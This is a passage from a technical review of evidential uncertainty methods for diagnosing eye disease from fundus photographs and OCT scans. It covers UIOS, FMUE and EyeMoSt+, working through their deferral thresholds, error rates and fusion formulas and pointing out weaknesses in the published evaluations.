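An image can be hard to classify because it provides little evidence or because it provides strong evidence for several diagnoses. The uncertainty score measures only the lack of evidence. The table shows three examples for a nine-class model like Wang and colleagues'.

| Evidence | *S* | Highest probability | *u* | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
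| 80 for one class, 1 for another | 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 40 for one class | 49 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 45 for each of two classes | 99 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The last image has the lowest uncertainty score, even though two diagnoses are tied. This is because *u* depends only on the total evidence, which is 90 for this image, the highest of the three. Wang and colleagues defer images with a *u* of 0.1158 or more, so their rule would send the second image to a doctor but not the third.

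Dissonance, the last column, measures conflict. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, compute it by comparing the beliefs in pairs:

$$\mathrm{diss} = \sum_i b_i \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j \, \mathrm{Bal}(b_i, b_j)}{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j} \qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_i, b_j) = 1 - \frac{|b_i - b_j|}{b_i + b_j}$$

The balance of a pair is 1 if the two beliefs are equal and close to 0 if one belief is much larger. In the third example, both beliefs are 0.455, so their balance is 1 and the dissonance is 0.455 + 0.455 = 0.91. If only one class has any belief, the dissonance is 0.

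Zhao and colleagues proved that the uncertainty score *u* and dissonance, which measures conflicting evidence, never add up to more than one, so strong conflict guarantees a low *u*. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with three classes. If their α values are 50, 1 and 1, *u* is 0.06. If all three are 50, the model gives every class the same probability, but *u* falls to 0.02.

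The two measures may suit different purposes. On six datasets of linked items, such as pages in a network, Zhao and colleagues found that *u* was best at detecting items from unfamiliar classes, while dissonance was best at detecting misclassified items from familiar ones. The same may not hold for retinal photographs, since these items were not images.

Unfamiliar images can also produce conflicting evidence rather than too little evidence. Jeong and colleagues gave a ten-class model a photograph of the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist above it. The model, which had a "parachute" class but none for statues, assigned a belief of 0.47 to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church", apparently because the statue looked like a spire. Its *u* was only 0.21, but its dissonance was 0.65. An eye with a disease outside the model's classes might cause the same problem if some of its lesions resembled diabetic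 retinopathy and others resembled a blocked vein.

A clinic could detect most conflicts without computing dissonance, because the top probability is also low when evidence conflicts. It is 0.46 in the third example, compared with 0.84 and 0.90 in the others. A rule that defers images with either a high *u* or a low top probability would defer both the second and third examples. Telling these two cases apart could still help a doctor, since conflict suggests which diagnoses to compare.

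### An ordinal version for retinopathy grades

The standard evidential classifier treats its classes as unrelated, but retinopathy grades have an order. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, El Bellaj, Benradi and colleagues (2026) built this order into an evidential model by replacing the choice among five grades with four yes-or-no questions: is the disease above grade 0, above grade 1, above grade 2 and above grade 3?

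The network outputs evidence for "no" and "yes" on each question, and each pair has its own two-class Dirichlet distribution. In an invented example, an eye might get these results:

| Question | Evidence for no | Evidence for yes | Probability of yes | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above grade 0? | 1 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Above grade 1? | 3 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Above grade 2? | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
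| Above grade 3? | 18 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of each grade. For example, grade 2 has a probability of 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, and grade 3 has a probability of 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The average *u* over the four questions is 0.20, but most of the uncertainty is about whether the disease is moderate or severe. A clinic that refers patients from grade 2 upwards might care more about the second question, where *u* is only 0.10.

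The four questions have separate outputs, and the published formulas don't guarantee that the answers are consistent. If the model gave a probability of 0.3 for "above grade 1" and 0.4 for "above grade 2", grade 2 would have a probability of −0.1. The penalty as published also differs from Sensoy and colleagues' version in that it applies to all evidence, including evidence for the correct answer.

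El Bellaj and colleagues compared the model with two ordinal models that did not use evidential training. The second also used the evidential model's lesion-query pooling, a step that combines information from small regions of the photograph.

| Model | Accuracy | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal model | 0.826 | 0.918 | 0.166 |
| Ordinal model with lesion queries | 0.823 | 0.914 | 0.098 |
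| Evidential ordinal model with lesion queries | 0.876 | 0.940 | 0.135 |

The evidential model was about five points more accurate than the others, but evidential training may not explain all the gain. Without a penalty that keeps the lesion queries from duplicating one another, the model's accuracy fell to 0.83 and its kappa to 0.90. When the KL penalty was not phased in, they fell to 0.82 and 0.90, slightly below both simpler models. This second drop supports Sensoy and colleagues' decision to introduce the KL penalty gradually.

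The mean *u* is harder to interpret because a lower average is not necessarily better. A useful score should be low for correct answers and high for wrong ones. El Bellaj and colleagues write that misclassified images tended to have higher uncertainty, and that images with high scores often had blur, poor lighting or unusual anatomy. They give no figures for how well *u* separated right answers from wrong ones, so a clinic could not estimate how many errors a given threshold would catch.

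The researchers pooled images from APTOS, Messidor-2 and part of EyePACS, then divided them into training, validation and test sets. The test images therefore came from the same three sources as the training images, so the study did not test the model at a new hospital, despite the "cross-dataset" in its title. The kappa of 0.940 shows that the model can grade photographs from a varied but familiar collection. A leave-one-dataset-out test could show whether *u* rises when the camera or patients are new.

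## Flagging unfamiliar retinal images with an uncertainty threshold

Wang and colleagues built their evidential classifier, UIOS, to decide which fundus photographs a doctor should check. The name is short for "uncertainty-inspired open set", where "open set" means that patients may have diseases outside the model's categories. Any photograph whose uncertainty score *u* reaches a fixed threshold goes to an ophthalmologist. They tested UIOS on typical and atypical cases of familiar diseases, on diseases absent from training, and on images that were not fundus photographs.

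### Training on typical cases

The team collected 10,034 photographs from five eye clinics with different camera models. Two trained graders labelled each photograph, and a retinal specialist settled disagreements. The nine categories were normal eyes, diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma, AMD, retinal detachment, blocked retinal veins, severe short-sightedness with retinal damage, central serous chorioretinopathy (fluid under the macula) and tigroid fundus (thin pigment that exposes deeper vessels). The team randomly assigned 6,016 photographs to training, 2,008 to validation and 2,010 to internal testing. It describes splitting by image rather than by patient, which may have inflated the internal results.

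All these photographs show clear signs of their category. Wang and colleagues put 3,716 less typical ones in a separate test set, including retinopathy with only microaneurysms, retinopathy with laser scars, AMD with only small or medium drusen, and PCV. A screening programme would see many of the milder cases.

UIOS uses ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, on photographs shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. The standard model in the comparison has the same network with softmax. UIOS instead uses the evidential formulas from the previous section, with an extra "temperature" loss that rewards belief *b* in the correct class *c*:

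$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TCE}} = -\ln\left(\frac{b_c}{\tau}\right) = -\ln b_c + \ln \tau$$

With nine classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, this loss (at τ = 1) is 0.20 if the correct class has evidence of 40 and 0.02 if it has 400. The loss grows without limit as evidence for the correct class approaches zero, so it strongly penalizes the model for giving a training image's correct class almost no evidence.

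The team raised the temperature τ from 0.01 to 1 during training to prevent low confidence early on. But in the published formula, τ only adds a constant to the loss, so it can't affect what the network learns. Either the software differs from the formula or the benefit comes entirely from rewarding belief.

### Choosing the threshold

The team chose the threshold on the validation photographs by maximising

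$$2 \times \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Here TPR is the share of the model's wrong answers that the threshold flags, and FPR is the share of correct answers it flags. Suppose one threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, and a lower threshold flags 90% and 20%. The first threshold scores 1.55 and the second 1.60, so the rule selects the second. Youden's index, the more common rule, is TPR minus FPR and would select the first.

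Doubling TPR makes the rule more cautious than it may appear, because wrong answers are rare. On the internal test set, UIOS got 40 photographs wrong and 1,970 right. Flagging one more error there would add 2/40, or 0.05, to the score, which would outweigh up to 98 more unnecessary deferrals. If the validation set had a similar number of errors, the threshold also depended on only about 40 photographs, and another sample might have given a noticeably different value.

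The resulting threshold was 0.1158. Since *u* is 9/*S* in a nine-class model, UIOS accepts a photograph only if *S* exceeds 77.7. *S* is the total evidence plus one for each class, so the total evidence must exceed about 69. A photograph with evidence of 60 for glaucoma and none for anything else would go to a doctor, even though its glaucoma probability would be 0.88.

### Accuracy with and without the deferred images

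Besides the internal and atypical sets, the team used 435 photographs from a public collection by the Joint Shantou International Eye Center (JSIEC). The table shows average F1, multiplied by 100.

| Test set | Standard model | UIOS, all images | UIOS, accepted images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 92.20 | 97.29 | 99.55 |
| JSIEC | 80.69 | 87.19 | 97.01 |
| Atypical cases | 64.74 | 77.15 | 91.91 |

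The study counts both the JSIEC and atypical sets as external, but several of the researchers work at JSIEC. If JSIEC was also one of the five training clinics, the JSIEC set was not fully external. The atypical set mainly tests the model on unfamiliar signs of disease rather than on images from a new hospital.

UIOS did better than the standard softmax model even without deferring any images, and nearly all of its improvement on unfamiliar photographs came from the temperature loss. Without that loss, the evidential model scored 94.02 on the internal set, 76.05 on JSIEC and 64.72 on the atypical cases. It was worse than the softmax model on JSIEC and no better on the atypical cases.

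The last column is not comparable with the other two because the team computed its F1 only on the photographs left after removing those with the highest uncertainty. Deferral did not correct any of the model's diagnoses. The standard model would probably score higher too if it could skip its least confident answers.

A fair comparison would have both models defer the same number of photographs. UIOS deferred 101 of the JSIEC photographs, so the standard model would defer the 101 on which it was least confident. The researchers could then count the errors each model made on its remaining 334. Repeating this for every deferral rate would give a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted images against the share of images accepted.

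The study tested other uncertainty scores, each with its own threshold. One was entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads its probabilities. Another came from an ensemble, which combined several versions of a network saved during one training run.

| Average F1 on accepted images | Entropy | Ensemble | UIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 99.05 | 98.66 | 99.55 |
| JSIEC | 81.35 | 93.24 | 97.01 |
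| Atypical cases | 82.66 | 78.14 | 91.91 |

UIOS had the highest F1 on all three sets, although its advantage over the ensemble on JSIEC was not statistically significant (p = 0.286). The study does not report how many of these photographs the other methods deferred. A method that deferred fewer would tend to score lower in this table, even if it was just as good at assigning higher uncertainty to errors than to correct answers.

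### How many images go to a doctor

The study's deferral rates, together with its sensitivities and image counts for each category, are enough to work out how many errors UIOS caught.

| | Internal | JSIEC | Atypical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 2,010 | 435 | 3,716 |
| Deferred | 196 (9.75%) | 101 (23.22%) | 1,767 (47.55%) |
| Deferred although correct | 162 (8.06%) | 67 (15.40%) | 1,118 (30.09%) |
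| Deferred and wrong | 34 | 34 | 649 |
| Accepted and wrong | 6 | 6 | 146 |
| Error rate, all images | 2.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| Error rate, accepted images | 0.3% | 1.8% | 7.5% |

Deferring photographs by UIOS's uncertainty score left fewer errors among the accepted ones than deferring the same number at random would have. On JSIEC, 6 errors remained, compared with about 31 under random deferral. On the atypical cases, 146 remained, compared with about 417.

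But the same threshold was not equally safe on every set. About one in 300 accepted answers was wrong on the internal set, compared with one in 13 on the atypical cases. A clinic that relied on the internal figure would greatly underestimate the risk for patients with early or unusual disease.

Some of the accepted errors were of the most harmful kind, in which a diseased eye is labelled as normal. UIOS did this in four of the six accepted errors on JSIEC. In 52 of the 146 on the atypical set, it labelled an eye from another category as normal, though some of these may have been tigroid eyes with no disease. It also accepted 126 atypical photographs of AMD and gave 26 of them a different diagnosis.

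UIOS was right on most of the photographs it deferred (83% of those from the internal set, 66% of those from JSIEC and 63% of the atypical ones). Doctors would have had to check nearly six deferred internal photographs to find one error, or about three from either of the other sets. Deferral improves the final diagnosis only if the doctor is right more often than the model on these photographs. An ophthalmologist would therefore have more room to improve on the model's answers for unfamiliar photographs than for typical ones.

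The overall deferral rates may be a poor guide to the workload in screening, where most people have no disease. UIOS deferred 2 of the 425 normal photographs in the internal set, but 20 of the 38 in JSIEC and 208 of the 561 in the atypical set. The JSIEC sample is small, but a programme with a similar rate would send about half of its healthy patients' photographs to a doctor.

### Diseases and images absent from training

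Ideally, UIOS would flag every image outside its nine categories. The main test used 1,380 photographs of six conditions absent from its training data, including retinitis pigmentosa (an inherited disease), macular holes and blocked retinal arteries. UIOS flagged 86.67% of them. The other 184 or so received a wrong label with low uncertainty, so a clinic using the threshold would have had no warning.

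| Type of image | Number | Flagged by UIOS | Flagged by entropy | Flagged by ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained diseases, five clinics | 1,380 | 86.67% | 82.61% | 79.20% |
| Untrained conditions, JSIEC | 502 | 82.27% | 83.27% | 81.08% |
| Unusable fundus photographs | 1,066 | 89.40% | 84.62% | 71.11% |
| OCT scans | 6,396 or 6,936 (the paper gives both) | 99.81% | 2.72% | 5.49% |
| OCT angiography (images of blood flow) | 304 | 99.01% | 0% | 100% |
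| Everyday photographs | 17,125 | 96.18% | 44.85% | 83.85% |

Entropy did slightly better than UIOS on the untrained JSIEC conditions, by about five images, and the ensemble did slightly better on OCT angiography, by about three. On the larger set of untrained diseases, entropy was only four points behind UIOS, even though it needs only the standard model's probabilities. These comparisons don't account for how often each method flagged familiar photographs.

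The choice of images made the JSIEC test of untrained conditions easier in some ways and harder in others. Of its 502 images, 159 were labelled only as blurred, so they tested image quality rather than unfamiliar disease. Another 50 showed a large optic cup, which is also a sign of glaucoma, one of the trained categories. To avoid confusion between categories, the researchers left out images of isolated signs such as cotton-wool spots, large exudates and laser scars. Some of those signs also occur in diabetic retinopathy, so the excluded images might have been among the hardest to flag.

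UIOS had its largest advantages on images that were not fundus photographs. Entropy flagged none of the 304 OCT angiography images, which means the standard model gave them all a confident diagnosis. Flagging such images is useful because staff can upload the wrong file, but it doesn't require an evidential model. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the medical AI company VUNO trained a simple classifier on 39 measurements, such as how circular the image is and whether its corners are dark. The classifier separated fundus photographs from other images with 99.9% accuracy on an external set, using images at an eighth of their original resolution.

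VUNO's classifier had an easier task in one respect, because it trained on examples of non-fundus images and UIOS did not. Two of the non-fundus sources in VUNO's external set are also listed as training sources. Even so, a clinic could reject most wrong files with a simple check before running the diagnostic model. UIOS would benefit from such a check, because it failed to flag about 650 everyday photographs. UIOS's results on retinal diseases absent from its training data matter more, because those images have the same round shape and dark corners as any other fundus photograph.

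### Applying the method to OCT scans

Several of the same researchers later applied the method to OCT. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), they replaced ResNet-50 with RETFound's OCT network. They kept its pretrained weights fixed, added and trained small layers, and put an evidential classifier at the end. Their model, FMUE (foundation model with uncertainty estimation), sorts single OCT slices into 11 categories. The team had 102,224 images of 784 people from two Topcon scanners, and this time they split the data by patient.

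They also chose the threshold differently, removing the most uncertain validation images one at a time until either accuracy or the share of diseased images among the rest fell below its starting level. Removing uncertain images normally raises accuracy, so the drop in the share of diseased images probably determined the threshold. A validation set with a different mix of healthy and diseased eyes could therefore have produced a different threshold.

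FMUE deferred 9.92% of the images in the internal test set. Its accuracy was 96.66% on all images and 98.62% on the ones it accepted. Peng and colleagues then used five public datasets to test FMUE and a version of UIOS trained on OCT images. The datasets included images from Zeiss, Heidelberg and other scanners that had produced none of the training images.

| Dataset | UIOS accuracy, all / accepted | UIOS deferred | FMUE accuracy, all / accepted | FMUE deferred |
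|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCTDL | 85.69% / 97.24% | 58.16% | 86.20% / 96.73% | 53.54% |
| OCTID | 78.09% / 92.91% | 67.27% | 78.09% / 94.24% | 64.18% |
| Kaggle | 76.90% / 93.61% | 71.80% | 76.80% / 96.36% | 72.50% |
| ROCC | 80.63% / 88.76% | 43.67% | 93.77% / 98.98% | 49.17% |
| RETOUCH | 79.46% / 82.24% | 11.22% | 91.66% / 99.18% | 65.02% |

FMUE's accepted answers were reliable on all five datasets, but it deferred about half or more of the images in each. For the five sets together, the paper reports 92.73% accuracy on accepted images and 47.86% deferral, but the separate results imply about 98% accuracy and 58% deferral. Either way, around half of the model's correct answers would have gone to a doctor. At a clinic with an unfamiliar scanner, FMUE would be fairly safe but would save much less work than its internal results suggest.

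In these studies, the threshold failed most clearly when the OCT-trained UIOS was tested on RETOUCH. The model's error rate was almost three times as high as on the internal set (20.5% against 7.1%), but its deferral rate was slightly lower (11.22% against 12.21%), so a clinic could not have noticed the problem by tracking how many images the model deferred. The model flagged only about 83 of its roughly 357 errors. The earlier fundus-trained UIOS had flagged nearly all the OCT scans it was given from the same collection, but those scans were a completely different kind of image from its training photographs. The difference between the RETOUCH scans and the OCT-trained model's training scans was much subtler.

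Peng and colleagues recognised that comparing the two models after deferral was unfair because each had excluded different images. They instead plotted accuracy against the percentage of images kept, and the average height of the curve was 97.03% for FMUE and 89.23% for UIOS. But this measure depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty score finds errors. FMUE was eight points more accurate on the external images before any deferral (88.75% against 80.66%), which could explain most of the gap. RETFound with an ordinary classifier reached 88.08%, so FMUE's advantage before deferral came mainly from the foundation model.

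The Kaggle dataset allows a fairer comparison because the two models had almost the same accuracy and deferral rate on it. UIOS made about 18 errors on 282 accepted images, while FMUE made about 10 on 275. These counts are small, but the difference suggests that the foundation model also improved the uncertainty score.

FMUE flagged 84.72% of 6,656 images of diseases outside its categories from the researchers' own clinic, and 89.55% of 497 such images from elsewhere. About 1,000 of the clinic's images received a confident wrong diagnosis. The external result is less impressive than it looks, because FMUE also flagged more than half of the images of familiar diseases in the external datasets. It may have flagged some of the 497 images because of the scanner used rather than the disease.

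Two ophthalmologists also classified 1,000 of the internal test images. Their average F1 scores were 61.93 and 76.72, compared with 95.17 for FMUE. They saw only one slice per case, whereas doctors normally examine a whole OCT volume. If a clinic sent a deferred slice to a doctor without the rest of the scan, the doctor might be less accurate than the model. FMUE's uncertainty was unrelated to whether the two doctors disagreed.

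The journal version, *Enhancing AI reliability* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), extended FMUE to 16 conditions. The model's F1 score was 95.74 on all internal test images and 97.44 on those it accepted. It flagged more than 85% of images that were of poor quality or showed diseases it had not been trained on, a similar share to the first version.

Many of the same researchers used a different confidence score for GlobeReady, described in *Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). GlobeReady diagnoses an image by finding the most similar labelled example. Its training included an evidential loss, but its confidence score comes from repeating the comparison 100 times with parts of the network randomly switched off. Flagging low-confidence fundus photographs raised its accuracy from 93.9%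 to 99.4% on a set from four Chinese hospitals. This supports deferring uncertain images in general, but it does not replicate the evidential score.

These follow-up studies come from overlapping teams. The code for UIOS is public, so another group could train the same kind of model on its own photographs. But most of the original photographs are confidential and researchers have to request them, which makes it harder to check the published error and deferral rates.

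## Weighing fundus photographs against OCT scans by confidence

UIOS and FMUE each classify a single image, but many eye clinics take both a fundus photograph and an OCT scan. EyeMoSt+, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, classifies an eye from both. It estimates the uncertainty of the prediction from each image and uses those estimates to combine the two predictions. If the photograph is badly exposed, for example, the OCT scan should count for more.

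### Four numbers for each image

EyeMoSt+ has one network for the photograph and another for the three-dimensional OCT volume. Each network ends in an evidential head, but this head does not output Dirichlet evidence as the one in UIOS does. Zou and colleagues adapted it from a method for predicting quantities, so it treats the label *y* as a number drawn from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and variance σ². The head outputs four numbers (γ, δ, α and β) that describe the likely values of that mean and variance:

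$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\right) \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

Together these form a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The predicted score is γ. A higher δ means the mean is more certain, and a higher α means the variance is more certain. β scales the variance.

The aleatoric uncertainty is the expected variance, and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the mean:

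$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1} \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\delta(\alpha - 1)}$$

An invented example shows how they work:

| | δ | α | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| OCT scan | 4 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.089 | 0.022 |

The epistemic uncertainty is always the aleatoric uncertainty divided by δ, although training may not separate the two kinds reliably.

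The model doesn't know the true mean and variance, so it averages over all their possible values. The result is a Student's t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but gives more probability to values far from the centre. Its centre is γ, and its other two parameters are the degrees of freedom *v* and the scale Σ:

$$v = 2\alpha \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\beta(1+\delta)}{\delta\alpha} \qquad \text{variance} = \Sigma\,\frac{v}{v-2}$$

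Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The photograph in the example has 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.4, so its variance is 0.4 × 5/3, or 0.667. The OCT scan has 20 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.111. Each variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties.

Zou and colleagues train each head to give the correct label a high probability under its t distribution. But a diagnosis is a category rather than a measurement with random error, so they add the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They multiply each image's cross-entropy by its total evidence, α + δ + 1/β, which increases the penalty for a wrong prediction if the head produced strong evidence for it.

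### Combining the two predictions

EyeMoSt+ weights each score by its degrees of freedom. If *u* is the predicted score and image 1 has fewer degrees of freedom than image 2, the fused values are

$$u_F = \frac{v_1 u_1 + v_2 u_2}{v_1 + v_2} \qquad v_F = v_1 \qquad \Sigma_F = \frac{\Sigma_1}{2} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - 2/v_1}{1 - 2/v_2}$$

Suppose the photograph's score for PCV is 0.9 and the OCT scan's is 0.3:

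| | Photograph | OCT scan | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for PCV | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Degrees of freedom | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Scale | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.233 |
| Variance | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.389 |

The fused variance is exactly halfway between the other two. This is true for any pair of images, because multiplying Σ_F by *v*₁/(*v*₁ − 2) gives

$$\text{variance}_F = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_1\frac{v_1}{v_1-2} + \Sigma_2\frac{v_2}{v_2-2}\right)$$

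The OCT scan gets 80% of the weight in the fused score but only half the weight in the fused variance. If the two images' errors were independent, the weighted score would have a variance of 0.2² × 0.667 + 0.8² × 0.111, or about 0.098. EyeMoSt+ gives a variance four times as high, so a poor photograph could cause a clinic to defer an eye with a clear scan.

A different problem is that the weights ignore scale. If the photograph's scale fell from 0.4 to 0.01, its variance would be 0.017, far below the scan's 0.111, but its weight would still be 0.2. Degrees of freedom measure how certain the estimate of a prediction's noise is, so a prediction can have many degrees of freedom and still be noisy.

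The fused variance also doesn't reflect disagreement between the two scores. It would be 0.389 whether they were 0.9 and 0.3 or both 0.3. *Multi-modal MRI Translation via Evidential Regression and Distribution Calibration* (2024) uses another fusion rule for the same distribution, and this rule accounts for disagreement by increasing the fused β when the individual predictions are far from the combined one.

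The original EyeMoSt weighted the two images in almost the opposite way. In *Reliable Multimodality Eye Disease Screening via Mixture of Student's t Distributions*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2023) took the fused score entirely from the image whose distribution had fewer degrees of freedom, reasoning that heavier tails make a prediction more robust. In the example, the original would output the photograph's 0.9 and diagnose PCV, while EyeMoSt+ would output 0.42 and diagnose AMD.

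### The penalty on fused confidence

Zou and colleagues assume that a second image should make the model more confident, because extra information reduces uncertainty. They therefore penalise EyeMoSt+ during training if either image's prediction is more confident than the fused one:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \sum_{m=1}^{2} \max(0,\, C_m - C_F)$$

If the confidence is 0.6 for the photograph, 0.9 for the OCT scan and 0.7 for the fused prediction, the penalty is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The researchers multiply this penalty by ten before adding it to the other losses.

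The confidence *C* comes from a softmax layer, not from the t distribution, so the model's two measures of certainty can conflict. The penalty pushes the fused confidence up to at least that of the more confident image, but the fused variance can never be lower than the smaller of the two images' variances.

The assumption is doubtful when the images disagree. If a photograph strongly suggests AMD and the scan strongly suggests PCV, a doctor would probably become less sure after seeing both. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) makes a similar objection to other evidential methods, which assume that adding a more certain opinion always reduces uncertainty.

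### Datasets and noise tests

Zou and colleagues used three datasets. They took 100 pairs of images from GAMMA, covering three grades of glaucoma, and rotated the test set so that every pair was in it once. They took 3,128 pairs from OLIVES, each showing either diabetic retinopathy or macular oedema. They also used their in-house Shantou set, which they split by patient.

The 2024 paper gives only the proportions of the Shantou split, but the 2023 paper lists 70 test pairs, 31 with AMD and 39 with PCV. The 2024 accuracies are consistent with 70 pairs, since 0.829 is 58 correct out of 70 and 0.814 is 57. Classifying one more eye correctly therefore raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

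The researchers added random noise to every pixel of either the photographs or the OCT scans. The table shows accuracy for several models, including TMC, an earlier method that combines Dirichlet evidence. Ordinary fusion joins the two networks' features before the final layer, while early fusion joins the images themselves.

| Model | GAMMA, clean | GAMMA, noisy photograph | GAMMA, noisy OCT | Shantou, clean | Shantou, noisy photograph | Shantou, noisy OCT |
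|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 0.700 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.457 | 0.443 |
| Early fusion | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.829 | 0.814 | 0.443 |
| TMC | 0.810 | 0.430 | 0.580 | 0.829 | 0.729 | 0.443 |
| EyeMoSt | 0.850 | 0.663 | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.829 |
| EyeMoSt+ (convolutional) | 0.860 | 0.675 | 0.850 | 0.829 | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| EyeMoSt+ (transformer) | 0.820 | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.787 | 0.671 |

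On the Shantou set, the convolutional EyeMoSt+ made no more errors with noisy OCT scans than with clean ones. Three of the other models scored 0.443 (31 out of 70) with the noisy scans, the same score a model would get by calling every eye AMD.

But a network trained without noisy images can fail on them for reasons unrelated to how it combines predictions. The 2023 paper lists colour changes and flips among its training augmentations, but not noise. A fairer comparison would include an ordinary model trained on noisy images, or one trained with the fundus photograph or the OCT scan sometimes removed.

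EyeMoSt+ was much less robust to noise in the GAMMA photographs. Even the lightest noise tested cut the convolutional version's accuracy from 0.860 to 0.675, about the same accuracy as early fusion. This may be because OCT scans alone are a weak basis for grading glaucoma in this dataset, and giving them more weight can't recover information that only the photographs contain. In *ETSCL*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on GAMMA's scans without the photographs, which had accuracies of 0.60 and 0.62.

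The original EyeMoSt did nearly as well as EyeMoSt+, despite its very different weighting. On the Shantou set, the two had the same accuracy on clean images and with noisy OCT scans, and differed by one eye with noisy photographs. The penalty on fused confidence also made little difference. Adding it raised correct answers from 56 to 57 with noisy photographs and left them at 58 with clean ones. So the particular formulas for weighting and ranking confidence are probably not the main reason the method is robust.

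The OLIVES results are hard to use. Most models had 100% accuracy on clean images, and the convolutional EyeMoSt+ scored 0.993. With noisy OCT scans, it scored 0.981, while the ordinary fusion model fell to 0.377. However, the results list two models with 100% accuracy but kappas of about 0.84, which is impossible because perfect accuracy always gives a kappa of 1.

The paper also doesn't state whether it kept each patient's OLIVES images together when splitting the data. The dataset has about 33 pairs per eye from repeated visits, so a random split would put images of nearly every test eye into the training set. But the proportions of the two diseases differ noticeably between the test set and the whole dataset, which suggests the split wasn't purely random.

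### Tests with one image missing

Clinics don't always have both types of image. To imitate this, Zou and colleagues replaced all the photographs or all the OCT scans in the Shantou test set with zeros. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on one type of image alone.

| Model | Accuracy without photograph | Accuracy without OCT scan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 0.443 | 0.443 |
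| TMC | 0.743 | 0.443 |
| Ensemble of fusion networks | 0.786 | 0.443 |
| EyeMoSt+ | 0.814 | 0.729 |
| Network trained only on the remaining image type | 0.786 | 0.800 |

EyeMoSt+ was the best of the two-image models in both tests. But without the OCT scan, it classified 51 eyes correctly, while a network trained only on photographs classified 56 correctly. Software can easily detect a missing file, so a clinic could switch to a single-image model for those patients. For patients with both images, EyeMoSt+ classified only two more eyes correctly than the photograph-only network.

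The published result for the original EyeMoSt without OCT scans must be wrong. The paper gives an accuracy of 0.669 and a kappa of 0, which would mean that the accuracy equals the agreement expected by chance. With 31 AMD eyes and 39 PCV eyes, chance agreement can't exceed 39/70, or 0.557. The same pair of figures appears among the OLIVES results, so this may be a copying error.

### The test on unfamiliar photographs

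The abstract of the EyeMoSt+ paper claims "strong generalization capabilities to out-of-distribution data". Besides the noise tests, the main evidence is an experiment in which Zou and colleagues replaced the photographs in the Shantou test set with ones from GAMMA but kept the original OCT scans and labels.

| Model | Correct with original photographs | Correct with GAMMA photographs |
|---|---|---|
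| Ordinary fusion | 56 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Ensemble | 58 of 70 | 54 of 70 |
| TMC | 58 of 70 | 55 of 70 |
| EyeMoSt | 58 of 70 | 54 of 70 |
| EyeMoSt+ | 58 of 70 | 57 of 70 |

EyeMoSt+ lost one correct answer and ordinary fusion lost twelve, a difference too large to dismiss. But EyeMoSt+ beat TMC by only two eyes.

More importantly, this test doesn't reproduce the conditions at a new hospital. Each GAMMA photograph showed a different person from the one in the OCT scan, so it contained no information about the patient's diagnosis, and the best a model could do was ignore it. EyeMoSt+ got 57 eyes right both with the GAMMA photographs and with blank ones, so the GAMMA photographs did no more harm than having no photograph.

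A new hospital would have its own OCT scanner and patients, and the photograph and the scan would both show the same unfamiliar eye, so the model could not fall back on a familiar scan. De Fauw and colleagues' system failed badly when the scanner changed. EyeMoSt+ might handle such a change better, but the photograph swap can't show whether it would.

Zou and colleagues also conclude that the method can detect OOD images. In their plots, uncertainty rises as they add noise, and confidence falls when they substitute GAMMA photographs, but they don't report how many unfamiliar images a threshold would flag or how many familiar ones it would flag by mistake. The fused confidence fell less than the photograph's own. That is reasonable when the model still has a good scan to use, but it makes the fused score a weaker warning that the photograph is unfamiliar. A clinic would do better to monitor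 each image's uncertainty separately.

### Whether the score finds errors

Zou and colleagues don't test EyeMoSt+ with a deferral threshold like the one in UIOS, but two of their measures suggest that such a threshold might not work well.

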